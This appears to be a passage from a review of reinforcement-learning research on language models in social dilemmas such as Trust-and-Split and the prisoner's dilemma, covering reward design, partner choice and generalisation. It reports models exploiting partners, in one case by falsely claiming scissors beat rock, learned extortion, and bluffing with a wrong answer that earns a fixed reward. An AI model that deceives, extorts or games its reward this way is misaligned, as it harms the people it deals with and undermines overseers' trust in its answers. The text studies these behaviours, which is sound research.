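Rewarding a model for both players' points gives the best result when two models trained this way play each other, but it teaches unconditional generosity, which a greedy partner can exploit. Models trained with Advantage Alignment lose little to greedy partners, though they take some advantage of generous ones. The method is also not fully reliable, since two of eight runs still produced greedy models and all three attempts with an Olmo 3 model broke down into malformed text.

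The partner a model trains against affects what it learns as much as the reward does. The researchers trained a Qwen model to maximize its own points in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, Qwen began to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors comparison that decides who values the coins more. When the fixed partner was a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner came to cooperate under the same reward, because cooperation earned more against a partner that retaliated.

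Taking account of a partner's learning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one player on its total points over five games, while its partner updated after each game. This let the first player learn how its moves changed what the partner learned. The first player ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10. The first player cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

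When they raised this player's payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs, every run ended in mutual cooperation. The partner, whose payoffs stayed the same, earned 2.86 points per round.

Training with varied partners may make such special methods unnecessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, not language models, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, and was not given its partner's type. These learners came to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning on their own points. Learners that faced only another learner ended in mutual defection, as did those that were given their partner's identity.

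Weis and colleagues traced this result to three steps:

1. Varied partners force a learner to work out during the game whom it is facing and to adapt.
2. A player that adapts is open to extortion, because its partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating. A new learner trained against such a player did learn to extort it.
3. When two extortionate players met, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and further training strengthened the change.

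It is unclear whether this works for language models. Piche and colleagues also trained models against stored earlier versions of themselves, but without the Advantage Alignment term, the models still became greedy in every run. Earlier copies of one model may be too similar to have the same effect as randomly drawn strategies.

### Small differences in the reward

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) trained two small models on several games, including an eight-round prisoner's dilemma. The reward was the player's own payoff minus penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. Because training compares each sample's reward with its group's average, a penalty affects learning only if it differs between samples. If two samples in a group earn 5 and 3 points, their advantages over the average are +1 and −1.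 Subtracting 2 from both lowers the rewards to 3 and 1 but leaves the advantages unchanged.

Arumugam and colleagues report that calculating advantages round by round solved this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, but their measure of exploitability fell only slightly, from about 0.33 to 0.312. Their published algorithm still subtracts the same penalty from every sample in a round, so the penalty would cancel in the same way. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from comparing payoffs round by round.

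A similar sensitivity appears outside social dilemmas. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles in which one answer always earned a fixed reward, even when it was wrong. The other answer, which was the honest one on the puzzles of interest, earned more but only with a valid justification. They compared a reward that checked the justification with a lottery that gave the reward at the model's initial success rate, so the average payoffs were equal at the start. In one setting, the honest answer initially earned 95 per cent as much on average as bluffing with the fixed-reward answer. Honesty fell early in all four runs with the checker, but it recovered and ended between 68 and 85 per cent because the model's justifications improved in time. All four lottery runs ended in bluffing.

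Cooperation could depend on timing in the same way, if a partner has to learn to reciprocate before the model stops cooperating.

### How far the habit spreads

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to four other two-player games, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4". The models generally played much as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. Those trained with the penalty still almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

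For the model trained on both players' points, this consistency was a mistake in one game. Each player earned 4 points if both chose the option labelled as defection, 1 if both chose the other, and nothing if they chose differently. Both players had to "defect" to reach the highest total, but the model almost always "cooperated" because it had learned to choose that option rather than to raise the total.

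The model trained on its own points had a similar limitation. When the researchers tested it with the training labels but swapped their meanings, it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating. When they used the new labels and reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, it cooperated as often as it had defected before. The payoffs did drive the learning, since a model trained with the labels reversed from the start also learned to defect. But the finished model had partly learned to prefer a label or a position in the table.

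This makes the evidence of wider selfishness hard to interpret. One test described a shared flat, where the options were to clean with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean alone. Choices were closer to random, though the model trained on its own points still leaned towards waiting. In another test, the prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last move but no payoffs, and this model chose "action4" after the partner's "action3" more often than chance. In both tests, the cooperative option had the lower number, as it did in training. Tennant and colleagues suggest that selfishness learned in one situation may spread to others, but they acknowledge that the model may just have carried over the order of the labels.

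*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the training and test games are too similar to show that the models learned a general principle.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, provides a more distant test. Singh trained three larger models on their own points against tit-for-tat for up to 200 updates. They then answered 200 questions about right and wrong and chose actions in 30 stories about matters such as corruption and loyalty. In the stories, a lower score means more ethical choices:

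| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Story score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.0% → 77.5% | 0.048 → 0.046 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 81.0% → 81.0% | 0.050 → 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.5% → 63.5% | 0.086 → 0.069 |

The answers hardly changed, and the story scores moved in different directions, so training on selfish payoffs had no consistent effect on moral judgment. Thirty stories are too few to rule out a small effect, and the training was much shorter than Tennant and colleagues'.

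The largest change came from rewards meant to make the models more ethical. When Singh added a reward for moral actions or moral reasoning to the game points, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions fell from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent, although its choices in the stories became slightly more ethical. Training on a simple game can therefore change a model's judgments well outside the game, but may not change them in the way the reward was meant to.
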